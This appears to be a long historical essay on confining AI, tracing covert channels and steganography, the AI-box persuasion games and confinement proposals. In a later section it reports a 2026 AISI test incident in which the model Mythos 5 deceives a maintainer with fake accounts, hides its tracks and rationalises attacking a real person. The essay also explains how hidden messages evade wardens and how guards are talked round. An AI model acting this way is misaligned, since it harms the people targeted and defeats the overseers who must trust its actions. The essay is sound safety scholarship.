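# Hidden signals and persuaded guards: from AI boxing to collusion and steganography in untrusted monitoring

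## Confinement and hidden messages in computer security, 1973 to 1998

Boxing, also called confinement or containment, means keeping an AI in an environment with few connections to the outside and monitoring all of them. A gatekeeper, who is a person or in later schemes another AI model, decides what leaves the box.

An AI trying to get past its gatekeeper can, broadly, either persuade the gatekeeper or send out a signal that the gatekeeper does not notice. People have argued about both methods since the 1980s. The problem became practical in the 2020s, because developers now use language models to check the output of other language models, and sometimes a model checks a copy of itself. If the two models cooperate, or hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking prose, the check fails without anyone noticing.

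Computer-security researchers and cryptographers worked out most of the concepts for thinking about hidden signals between 1973 and 1998. In their examples, the untrusted party was a borrowed program or a prisoner writing messages.

### The borrowed program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, considered a common situation in which a customer runs a program owned by someone else and has to give it private data for it to do its job. Lampson called the program the service. Designers already knew how to stop a service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it, but they could not stop it from sending its owner the data that the customer had deliberately provided.

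A service can also harm a customer by doing bad work, but the customer can then show the wrong answers when asking for compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no trace. The confinement problem is how to constrain a service so that it can pass information only to its caller. Lampson wanted a solution that would hold for any program, including one written to leak. He accepted that confinement might stop many honest programs from working, as long as no dishonest program could get data out.

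Some of the leaks on his list are crude. The service can remember the data until its owner next runs it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. Others are stranger. The service can encode data in the customer's bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. A lock that keeps two programs from using a file at once also lets one program detect whether the other has the file open. And a service that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use changes the performance of the whole machine, which any program running at the same time can measure.

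Lampson sorted these into three kinds. Storage channels run through anything that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, then or later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, with extra information encoded in them. Covert channels, in his original narrow sense, are things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. Load is a noisy signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the data through reliably, however small the service's effect on the load, as long as it is not zero, although this may take a long time.

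Channels like these exist because programs on one machine share its resources. When one program uses disk space, memory or processor time, less is left for the others, and they can detect the shortage. Jonathan Millen, a security researcher, recalled in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999) that he learned this at a meeting about an experimental secure operating system. He had just finished a mathematical proof that the core of the system obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal statement of military secrecy rules. The designer then explained how a program with access to secrets could signal to one without by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but it covered only access to data, and the amount of free disk space did not count as data.

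### Isolation, transitivity, masking

Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Given that, confinement needs only *total isolation*, the rule that a confined program may not call any other program. The rule is useless in practice because it must also ban calls to the supervisor, the central part of the operating system, which every program needs to read a file or even to get its turn on the processor.

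The second rule, *transitivity*, is less strict. It lets a confined program call other programs, as long as each one is either confined or trusted. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted, by which Lampson meant that the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. That belief can be wrong even if the supervisor is not malicious, because data may leak through it by paths so obscure that its designers overlook them.

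For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. Customers would even write their own bills, much as a buyer states the price in a purchase order and the seller may refuse the job, though Lampson conceded that this sounds absurd. To mask system load, the supervisor has to make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, for example by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity to hide the real pattern. Lampson expected this to take a lot of computing resources. His less demanding alternative was to tolerate some leakage and limit the channel capacity, which is the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry reliably per use.

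Blocking every channel requires knowing every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples were all the ones he had been able to think of. A designer can therefore use the rules to deal with a known leak, but they offer no assurance about unknown ones. People returned to this limitation when they considered how to confine AI.

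The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for firms selling secure systems to the US government, left a second gap, though it hardly looked like one at the time. The guide excluded any channel that only administrators could exploit, on the grounds that administrators have to be trusted anyway and have easier ways to leak secrets. This is sensible for vetted staff and an ordinary program, but much less so if the confined program can hold a conversation with the administrator.

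### A wider meaning, and a speed limit

By Millen's account, researchers extended Lampson's term "covert channel" to include storage channels and timing channels. In a timing channel, one program affects how long something takes and another program measures the time. What Lampson had called legitimate channels became the subject of a separate field, information hiding. Millen drily questioned how much these changes had clarified, since nobody could reliably tell a storage channel from a timing channel.

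| Example | Lampson's term in 1973 | Usage by 1999, after Millen |
|---|---|---|
| A file that the service writes and its owner reads | Storage channel | Covert channel (storage) |
| The load that the service puts on the machine | Covert channel | Covert channel (timing) |
| Extra meaning encoded in the bill | Legitimate channel | Information hiding |

Meanwhile, definitions of covert channels grew more abstract. The National Computer Security Center collected five. Under the last, from 1990, a communication between two parties on a system is covert if the security policy forbids communication between them. The same signal can therefore be covert on one system and ordinary on another. For example, every signal between two users is a breach if the policy forbids them to exchange anything, but some are permitted if the policy allows messages from the first user to the second. For most purposes,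 it is enough to define a covert channel more loosely, as any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

Once engineers accepted that they could not close every channel, they had to decide how much leakage to allow. The US Department of Defense addressed this in its 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers, the "Orange Book". Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* set the threshold for a "high" rate at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Closing them would have slowed the machine for everyone, and some were so deep in the design that removing them was impractical.

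Terminal speed is an odd measure, though, because the harm depends on the size of the secret. Millen observed that the most valuable thing on a machine is probably a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit per second, a rate acceptable under the guideline, the whole key would leak in under nine minutes.

Exploiting a covert channel is hard. An attacker has to plant a program that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it slowly, while a cooperating program listens at the other end and neither sets off an alarm. Researchers could demonstrate this in the laboratory. Millen reported that Bob Morris, at a workshop, answered the question of whether anyone had done it in a real attack with one word, "Yes". The answer came without an example, so it is only weak evidence that such attacks had happened.

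### The prisoners' problem

In all of these cases, the two communicating programs are not supposed to be in contact. The other half of this history concerns parties who are allowed to talk under supervision but want to say more than the supervisor would permit. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories gave this problem its standard form in a paper he presented in 1983 and published in 1984.

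*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells the story of Alice and Bob, two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden, Willie, reads every letter. If he sees anything in cipher, both go into solitary confinement. Ordinary encryption is therefore no use to them, because it hides what a message says but not the fact that there is a secret. They need steganography, which hides a message inside other content so that an observer does not suspect it is there.

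Simmons's warden lets the letters through partly because he hopes to forge one and fool a prisoner with it. The prisoners expect this, so they will write only if they can check that a letter is genuine. This detail reflects the problem's origin in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces it to 1978, when the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed the messages to carry digital signatures that the Americans could not forge, and the Americans needed to be sure that the messages contained only the agreed facts. Simmons discovered that the signatures themselves could carry an undetectable hidden message. At first it could be only a couple of bits long, but twenty years later it could potentially be a couple of hundred.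 Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, supposed that an approved message has two coded forms that decode to exactly the same text. The inspector decodes whichever one arrives and finds what he expected. The receiver can tell the two forms apart, so he also learns one extra bit, which is the form the sender picked. Strictly speaking, nothing is hidden in the message, because the information is in the choice between two forms that the inspector regards as the same.

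Anderson's 1996 paper *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* showed that the prisoners don't always need a secret key agreed before their arrest, which people had assumed was necessary. It can be enough for the sender to know the recipient's public key, the half of a cipher key that its owner publishes for anyone to use. Keeping two parties from ever meeting in private is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, although Anderson's result depended on the kind of warden they faced.

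### Wardens who read and wardens who rewrite

A passive warden monitors what passes and raises the alarm if he detects something unauthorised. An active warden also alters what passes, trying to remove any hidden message whether or not he has detected one. A hidden message can get past a passive warden if it looks innocent, but to get past an active warden it must also survive the alterations.

Wartime postal censors altered mail to disrupt any hidden messages. They deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in the post in case the time meant something, and rephrased telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Without knowing the code, the censor had broken the signal by changing a word that should not have mattered, and the puzzled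 reply revealed that the telegram had contained one. Researchers use the same method when they have one language model reword another's output.

Anderson gave two conditions under which an active warden can block a hidden channel completely. The warden must understand the medium at least as well as the prisoners do, and the hidden part must separate cleanly from the open part, so that he can replace the hidden part with noise and leave the open part unchanged. If the two cannot be separated cleanly, he can only reduce the rate of the hidden channel. Willie can generally make the same changes to a picture that Alice can make without spoiling it. But if he does not know which details she used, he has to scatter his changes, and some of hers will survive. If a message lies in the events of a story rather than its wording, rewording will not remove it, and Willie would have to change the plot.

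There is also a limit to how much a warden can alter the letters. If he garbles every one, he effectively stops the prisoners from communicating, and if he was willing to do that, he could have barred them from writing in the first place.

### What the warden can notice

A passive warden wins just by becoming suspicious, so the prisoners need a way to measure how suspicious a letter is. Christian Cachin proposed one at a workshop in 1998. The fuller version, *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), treats the warden as a statistician deciding whether a letter came from an innocent person or from someone with something to hide.

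Write C(x) for the probability that an innocent writer sends the text x, and S(x) for the probability that a writer who is hiding a message sends it. The relative entropy between the two is

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log₂( C(x) / S(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible text. It measures how far apart the two patterns of writing are, and it is never negative. It equals zero only if they are identical, so that every text is exactly as likely to come from a conspirator as from an innocent writer. In that case reading the letter tells the warden nothing about whether it hides a message, and he might as well guess with the envelope still sealed. Cachin's term for this was perfect security.

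Even when the relative entropy is above zero, it limits how well the warden can detect hidden messages. If he must never accuse an innocent prisoner and the relative entropy is ε, he will miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2 to the power −ε. For ε = 0.1, that is about 93 percent. But relative entropy adds up over independent letters, so fifty letters of the same kind bring the total to 5, and the prisoners' guaranteed chance of escaping notice drops to about 3 percent.

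Small changes don't guarantee safety either. If all innocent texts follow some pattern and the altered ones break it, the warden can identify an altered text with certainty, however slight the change. Cachin's measure, relative entropy, is infinite for such a scheme.

Cachin acknowledged weaknesses in the model. A well-encrypted message is indistinguishable from random bits, so if the prisoners normally exchanged random bits, encryption would score zero, meaning perfect security, but no warden would permit such a correspondence. The result is only as good as the description of innocent messages it relies on, and that description is hard to produce for real text, images or sound. The measure also covers only the passive warden, and doesn't measure how well a hidden message would survive rewriting.

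### Counting the bits in a choice of words

Information theory measures the capacity of a hidden message in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two options. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, an account of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, gives the example of a sender equally free to choose among sixteen messages. Sixteen is 2 to the fourth power, so the choice carries four bits. In general, a free choice among k equally acceptable wordings can carry log₂(k) bits.

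A letter with fifty places where any of four wordings would do can carry 100 hidden bits, because each choice carries log₂(4) = 2 bits. The letter has 4⁵⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and they all mean the same thing to the warden. A hundred bits is enough to identify ten of Simmons's thousand silos. Millen's 512-bit key would take 256 such choices, or a few pages of prose.

That figure assumes that innocent writers use the four wordings equally often, but people have habits. Suppose an innocent writer uses the first wording 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A prisoner who keeps to those proportions gives nothing away, because the relative entropy stays at zero, but each choice now carries at most about 1.36 bits and the whole letter about 68. If he uses all four wordings equally, he gets his 100 bits back, but he departs from the innocent pattern by about 0.64 bits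 at every choice, or 32 over the letter. At that level, Cachin's bound guarantees him almost no protection from detection. By an identity that Cachin uses, 1.36 and 0.64 must add up to 2, so the capacity the prisoner gains by ignoring normal writing habits equals the relative entropy he adds.

An active warden could destroy the message without statistical analysis by choosing all fifty wordings again at random, which would preserve the letter's meaning. He would need to know which wordings are interchangeable, and in the 1990s only a person could judge that for ordinary prose. Anderson and Petitcolas called it an open question whether a computer could alter natural text without a human noticing. They suspected it would also be hard to write a program that detects such changes made by a human.

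## The boxing debate and the persuadable gatekeeper, from 1986

Designers of secure systems could leave trusted administrators out of their covert-channel analysis, but this omission became a weakness once people began planning for programs smarter than the administrators.

### Sealed hardware and the helpful prisoner

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves and saw such machines as a threat to the existing order. According to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Drexler thought people could still use these machines safely if they built rules into them or physically confined them, and examined the results before using them.

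Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. This prisoner's only advantage is speed, and Vinge expected a mind of a better kind to differ from ours far more. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at a single human insight even after running for a thousand years.

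This appeal to intuition skips some steps. A prisoner who waits decades for each reply learns very slowly about the people outside, and those people can decline any advice they don't understand. Vinge answered a similar point about Drexler's other safeguard, built-in rules, by arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The same pressure would act on owners who boxed their machine and discarded most of its advice.

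Vinge's masters don't know they are freeing anyone, because the escape is a side effect of following a good suggestion. The stronger claim that dominated the next decade was that a guard could open the box even if he understood exactly what he was doing and had promised himself never to do it.

### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, kept meeting people who suggested building an AI and keeping it isolated. He usually replied that humans are not secure systems and that a superintelligence would talk its way out. They usually answered that they could always say no and could not imagine any words that would change their minds.

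So Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself over a text chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay the doubter if he failed to get out of the box. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean that July with $20. Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that both men had been sure they would not release him, and that both did.

The players in those two games had agreed on only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules after the second game, adding that he had kept to the AI's side of them voluntarily in both:

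- The players talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to stay engaged throughout, and the AI player cannot lose before time is up unless he concedes.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI. He may not consult friends or a committee.
- The AI player may lie and manipulate without limit inside the story, but may not offer real money or arrange real threats.
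- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. If he types the words by mistake or because of a trick, the AI has not won.
- The AI player decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce one, and it works.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
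- Neither player ever reveals more than the outcome, unless both agree.

In theory, the gatekeeper cannot lose. One forum reader whom Yudkowsky quotes pointed out that, as gatekeeper, he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Yudkowsky did not claim that the game was balanced. He wanted to settle a dispute, and the game would do that even if one side had no chance of winning.

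The rules leave out the kind of escape that Vinge had in mind. The AI does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology device, or gives it "input-only" access to the internet, meaning that it can request web pages but not post anything. Yudkowsky listed both as things a real AI could obviously use to get loose. Input-only access is an example of what Lampson called a legitimate channel. A program has to send an address to fetch a page, and it can encode information in the address it chooses. A hundred characters drawn from an alphabet of 64 can carry 600 bits, more than the 512-bit key in Millen's example. Because the game ignores this, it can test only whether people yield to persuasion, and a gatekeeper's win does not show that the box is safe.

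### Later games

Yudkowsky played three more times after people began offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000 if he could talk the gatekeeper into releasing him. He checked first that the players could afford to lose the money. These gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced that they could resist a superintelligence. He won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. The only hint he gave about his method was that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way."

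*AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports that Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games and, like Yudkowsky, won many but not all of them. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him and had to listen for at least two hours, whereas Corwin approached his subjects himself and set no time limit.

The best-documented win is by a player known as Tuxedage, who had lost a game in January 2013 and became convinced that winning was easier than people assumed. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage then won once in each role, first as gatekeeper and then as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. By then Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that gatekeepers could no longer type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other sites during play. As the AI, Tuxedage prepared a script, controlled the pace, worked on the gatekeeper's emotions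 and kept in reserve a method meant to make the gatekeeper lose his sense of reality. Tuxedage later lost two more games, and described any win by the AI as a statistical anomaly, since the gatekeeper ought to win by default.

A decade later, a software engineer posting as Datawitch agreed to play the game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had first dismissed it as a waste of time, believing it was impossible to lose. Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a conversation of about four hours that ended with the gatekeeper, exhausted and still not quite believing it, typing the words that released the AI. The two had changed the rules slightly, playing without money at stake and without announcing the game in advance.

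*i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* is an AI player's account of losing to a bureaucratic gatekeeper after 2 hours and 20 minutes. Every proposal had to go to a colleague for checking or turned out to be illegal to test, and the delays made everything take three times as long. By the end, the AI in the story had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones and a cloud of nanobots that it had designed and the gatekeeper's engineers had approved. Most people would describe that as an escape, but under the rules the AI player clearly lost, because the gatekeeper never gave the words of release.

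### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The people he argued with had said that *no* words could move a determined person, and a single real counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The counterexample is more impressive because the player in the box had only human intelligence and two hours. But the results can't show that boxing would fail in practice, or how often, because nobody recorded how many people played, who they were and what happened each time.

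The counterexamples are also hard to verify. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that when the logs are secret, an outsider cannot tell whether the AI player persuaded the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper took a bribe, or the gatekeeper chose to accept a reputation for weakness in order to warn the world about AI. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret because he thought every reader would conclude that *this* argument would never have worked on them, forgetting that he would have used a different one against them. Datawitch added that the conversation contained things neither player wanted online and would have gone differently without the promise of privacy. These are good reasons to withhold a transcript, but they don't show that the result is real. The commenter proposed that a trusted outsider read each log and answer a few fixed questions, such as whether any real-world reward had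 changed hands. Something close to this has happened once, when a reader of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

Both the choice of players and selective reporting distort the record. Yudkowsky's early policy was to play only people who actually advocated boxes and could not imagine losing, so the 2002 games did test the right opponents. But those opponents belonged to a small circle that took superintelligence seriously and prided itself on following an argument wherever it led. Some readers suspected that people who try to act on long chains of reasoning about enormous stakes might be easier to persuade than a prison officer used to hearing prisoners' appeals. One commenter who had won as gatekeeper had never thought the win worth posting about, and wondered how many others had done the same.

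Another commenter, equally sure of winning, offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 on holding out against any human player, and expected no takers. At those odds, the AI player should accept if the chance of winning is better than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. But a gatekeeper who loses far less often than that can still be inadequate, because a real one has to hold out in every conversation. If a guard gives in once in every hundred conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance that the guard has let the AI out at least once passes 50 percent by the seventieth.

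The gatekeeper in the game knows that nothing terrible will happen if the AI gets out, and that surely makes it easier to give in. Datawitch conceded this but replied that a real guard would have a much harder job, facing a more capable opponent in eight-hour shifts, day after day. Datawitch did not claim that the two differences cancel out, and counted the AI players' wins as at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could do the same. Neither effect has been quantified, so it is difficult to say which is larger.

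The most practical objection, made by a commenter on the frustrated AI player's post, is that the natural response to a persuasive machine would be to sleep on it and consult other intelligent people, which the rules forbid. SoundLogic's experience suggests that time to think would help a good deal. Soon after the game, SoundLogic was unsure whether releasing the AI had been right. Later, after a fair amount of thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision and described it as a phase that had lasted a while and then passed. If persuasion of this kind wears off, requiring two signatures a week apart for any release would defeat much of it. In 2002, Yudkowsky had suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI could talk to each member in secret, but said he did not have time to run them.

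Later writers on boxing, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, treated this danger as a form of social engineering, the security term for getting into a system by manipulating the people who run it.

### Measured persuasion

By 2025, researchers could test actual AI systems on members of the public, with random assignment and thousands of conversations. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents also received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up closer to its side by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who had none. This turns even odds into 1.81 to 1, so the model was the more persuasive debater in only about 64 percent of the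 pairings that had a winner. Without the personal facts, it had no clear advantage.

Losing a debate carries no penalty, whereas a gatekeeper has a reason to resist persuasion. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the gatekeeper's situation in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct quiz answers while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned a bonus for success, succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68 percent. The model succeeded more often when steering people towards right answers (about 88 percent) than towards wrong ones (about 46 percent). But its lead over the human persuaders was largest for the wrong answers, where being persuaded cost people money.

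The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it on how to persuade made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the individual. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, attitudes moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 among people who had started out opposed. The most persuasive methods worked mainly by packing the conversation with factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false.

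These effects are large for political persuasion, where a television advertisement typically shifts people very little, but they don't show that a model could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. A person who starts at 5 out of 100 on releasing an AI and moves by 26 points is still firmly against it. The participants also hadn't promised in advance to refuse and had no colleague to ask, as a gatekeeper might. The result about false claims is probably more worrying for a gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's rules let the AI player invent the result of any test, which looked like a convenience for the game. A model that makes factual-sounding claims faster than anyone can check them has some of the same advantage over a real person.

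### The maintainer

In July 2026 a model tried to get something past a gatekeeper who had not agreed to take part in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

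One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get in through real software by submitting malicious code to a public open-source project. The gatekeeper here was the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake accounts and used them to press for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm and says its staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

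Hardly any of this would have counted in the AI-box game. Yudkowsky's rules excluded trickery, and the maintainer was supposed to approve the code without knowing what it did. The rules also gave the gatekeeper no committee to consult, which critics saw as unfair to the gatekeeper. Mythos 5 used accounts of invented people to play the part of a committee. Consulting others protects a gatekeeper only if he knows who they are. But unlike a player in the game, the maintainer had no time limit and could inspect the code itself, so he or she could ignore everything the accounts wrote and still reach the right answer. AISI does not find this very reassuring. It says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

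AISI had left the test environment open, so the incident was not an escape. Its staff ran the challenge 122 times on seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, including one in which an agent left public offers of collaboration for other agents. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. Some runs had a faulty task description that led the model to believe no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought the instruction necessary.

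A possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, since it had called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI (2026) returned to the question that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes the tests. The researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In parallel, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

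After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm, but with 16 edits it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3 and 31 percent. The researchers acknowledge that developers would normally put such an order in the model's instructions, where it might have more effect than in the model's own notes. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

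Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's own monitoring would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. A model's reasoning can therefore persuade a gatekeeper who reads it, even when the model has not tried to persuade anyone.

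## Confinement as a technical problem for AI, 2010 to 2018

By 2010, people had argued about boxing in essays, mailing lists and chat games, but had produced hardly anything that an engineer could build or a mathematician could check. Over the next eight years, a handful of philosophers and computer scientists turned boxing into a research problem. They returned to Lampson's 1973 vocabulary, listed the channels an AI might use, and proposed designs specific enough for others to criticize. No AI yet needed confining, so almost all of this work is theoretical.

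### The leakproof singularity

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the possibility of a singularity, a runaway process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then design even better ones. He suggested running the early generations inside a simulated world, where they could act freely and people could study them before deciding whether to give them access to our world. He called the ideal case, a simulation from which nothing gets out, a leakproof singularity.

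Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that never affects us is useless to us, and we can't learn from it without observing it, which lets information out of the simulation. The observers can also open the simulation, so a system that understood people well enough could get them to do so through its behavior, even if it never spoke to them.

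Lampson had worried only about data getting out, but Chalmers also wanted to keep information about people from getting in. He advised designers not to talk to the systems or give them human texts, and to remove quirks that could let an intelligent inhabitant of the simulated world infer that somebody had designed it. He expected a superintelligence to find clues anyway, and to escape if it wanted to. He was more hopeful about confining systems closer to human ability, and thought an imperfect simulation was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

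### Yampolskiy's definition

*Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the problem precise. Using Lampson's terms, it defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people confining it have authorised the exchange. Including legitimate channels makes the problem much harder, because an answer the operators authorised may also contain something they did not authorise, such as a hidden message or an argument that persuades the reader.

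An AI could try to influence its guard without asking to be released. A forum post titled *Roman V Yampolskiy paper* quotes an example in which the AI unsettles a religious guard by pointing out contradictions in his scripture.

One of Yampolskiy's proposals uses homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data while it stays encrypted. The AI would receive the important modules of its own program only in encrypted form, so it could run them but not study them. A question raised in the forum post is why he stopped at the important modules, since encrypting the whole AI would make the other measures mostly unnecessary. Encrypting the whole AI would close many covert channels, because the steps of an encrypted computation are the same whatever the data, so the machine's load and timing, which carried information in Lampson's examples, would reveal nothing. But somebody has to decrypt the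 answer to read it, and encryption does not restrict what the answer contains. It also makes computing far slower.

Yampolskiy mainly proposed limiting the AI to extremely short answers. He thought secure long-term confinement was unlikely and hoped only to give researchers some time. He also advised never letting an AI out of the box.

### Oracles and interpreters

Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of oracles. An oracle is an AI whose only intended channel to the world is its answers to questions. They listed many ways an oracle could misuse that channel, including manipulating, bribing or blackmailing its questioners, pretending to be benevolent, and giving answers whose effects would eventually lead to its release. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted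 AI but would still be dangerous.

They also considered using a separate AI as an interpreter. The oracle would pass its answer to the interpreter, which would restate it for the humans, so they would never see the oracle's own words. The three authors saw no gain in security. To restate a superintelligent answer correctly, an interpreter has to understand both the answer and its readers. It therefore needs roughly the abilities that made the oracle dangerous, and the operators have to trust or confine it too. A much simpler interpreter would avoid that problem but fail Anderson's test for an active warden, who must understand the medium at least as well as the prisoners do. It might remove odd wording, but it would still pass on a bad plan.

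Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider audience. He divided boxing into physical and informational containment. Physical containment keeps the machine from affecting anything except through a few chosen outputs. It has to block unintended effects too. For example, a computer without a transmitter might still produce radio signals by switching its circuits in patterns, so Bostrom suggested surrounding it with metal mesh. Informational containment restricts what may pass through the chosen outputs.

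He treated boxing as one of several ways to limit what a machine can do, alongside giving it poor hardware or data, making it depend on rewards that people control, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. He found none of them satisfactory. A completely isolated machine provides no benefit, and he argued that with even a minimal channel, safety can't be fully guaranteed.

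### A precedent from computer security

An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which Yudkowsky had founded, addressed the question, fair at the time, of why anyone should study the escape of machines that did not exist. It cited the precedent of covert channels, which researchers had successfully studied decades before anyone saw them "in the wild".

The dates are hard to confirm because Millen could offer little evidence of real attacks in 1999. If the essay is right about them, the precedent shows that people can usefully describe a security problem long before it arises. It is less encouraging about solving one, since the official guidance after a decade of study was to measure the leaks and tolerate the slow ones. Tolerating a slow leak is reasonable when a channel leaks a file bit by bit, but much less reasonable if a single short message could free a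 superintelligence.

The MIRI essay also noted that, unlike ordinary software, an AI that can model its programmers can choose its behaviour to influence what they believe. It may pass a safety inspection because it has worked out what will pass, and in that case the inspectors learn very little from a good result.

### Containers for testing

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treated boxing as a software engineering problem. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person. Developers will want to test such a system before using it, but testing may itself be dangerous, because the system could tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or persuade the staff to do something unwise. The container therefore has to protect the test results as well as the outside world, and disconnecting the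 machine from the internet does not stop it from falsifying those results.

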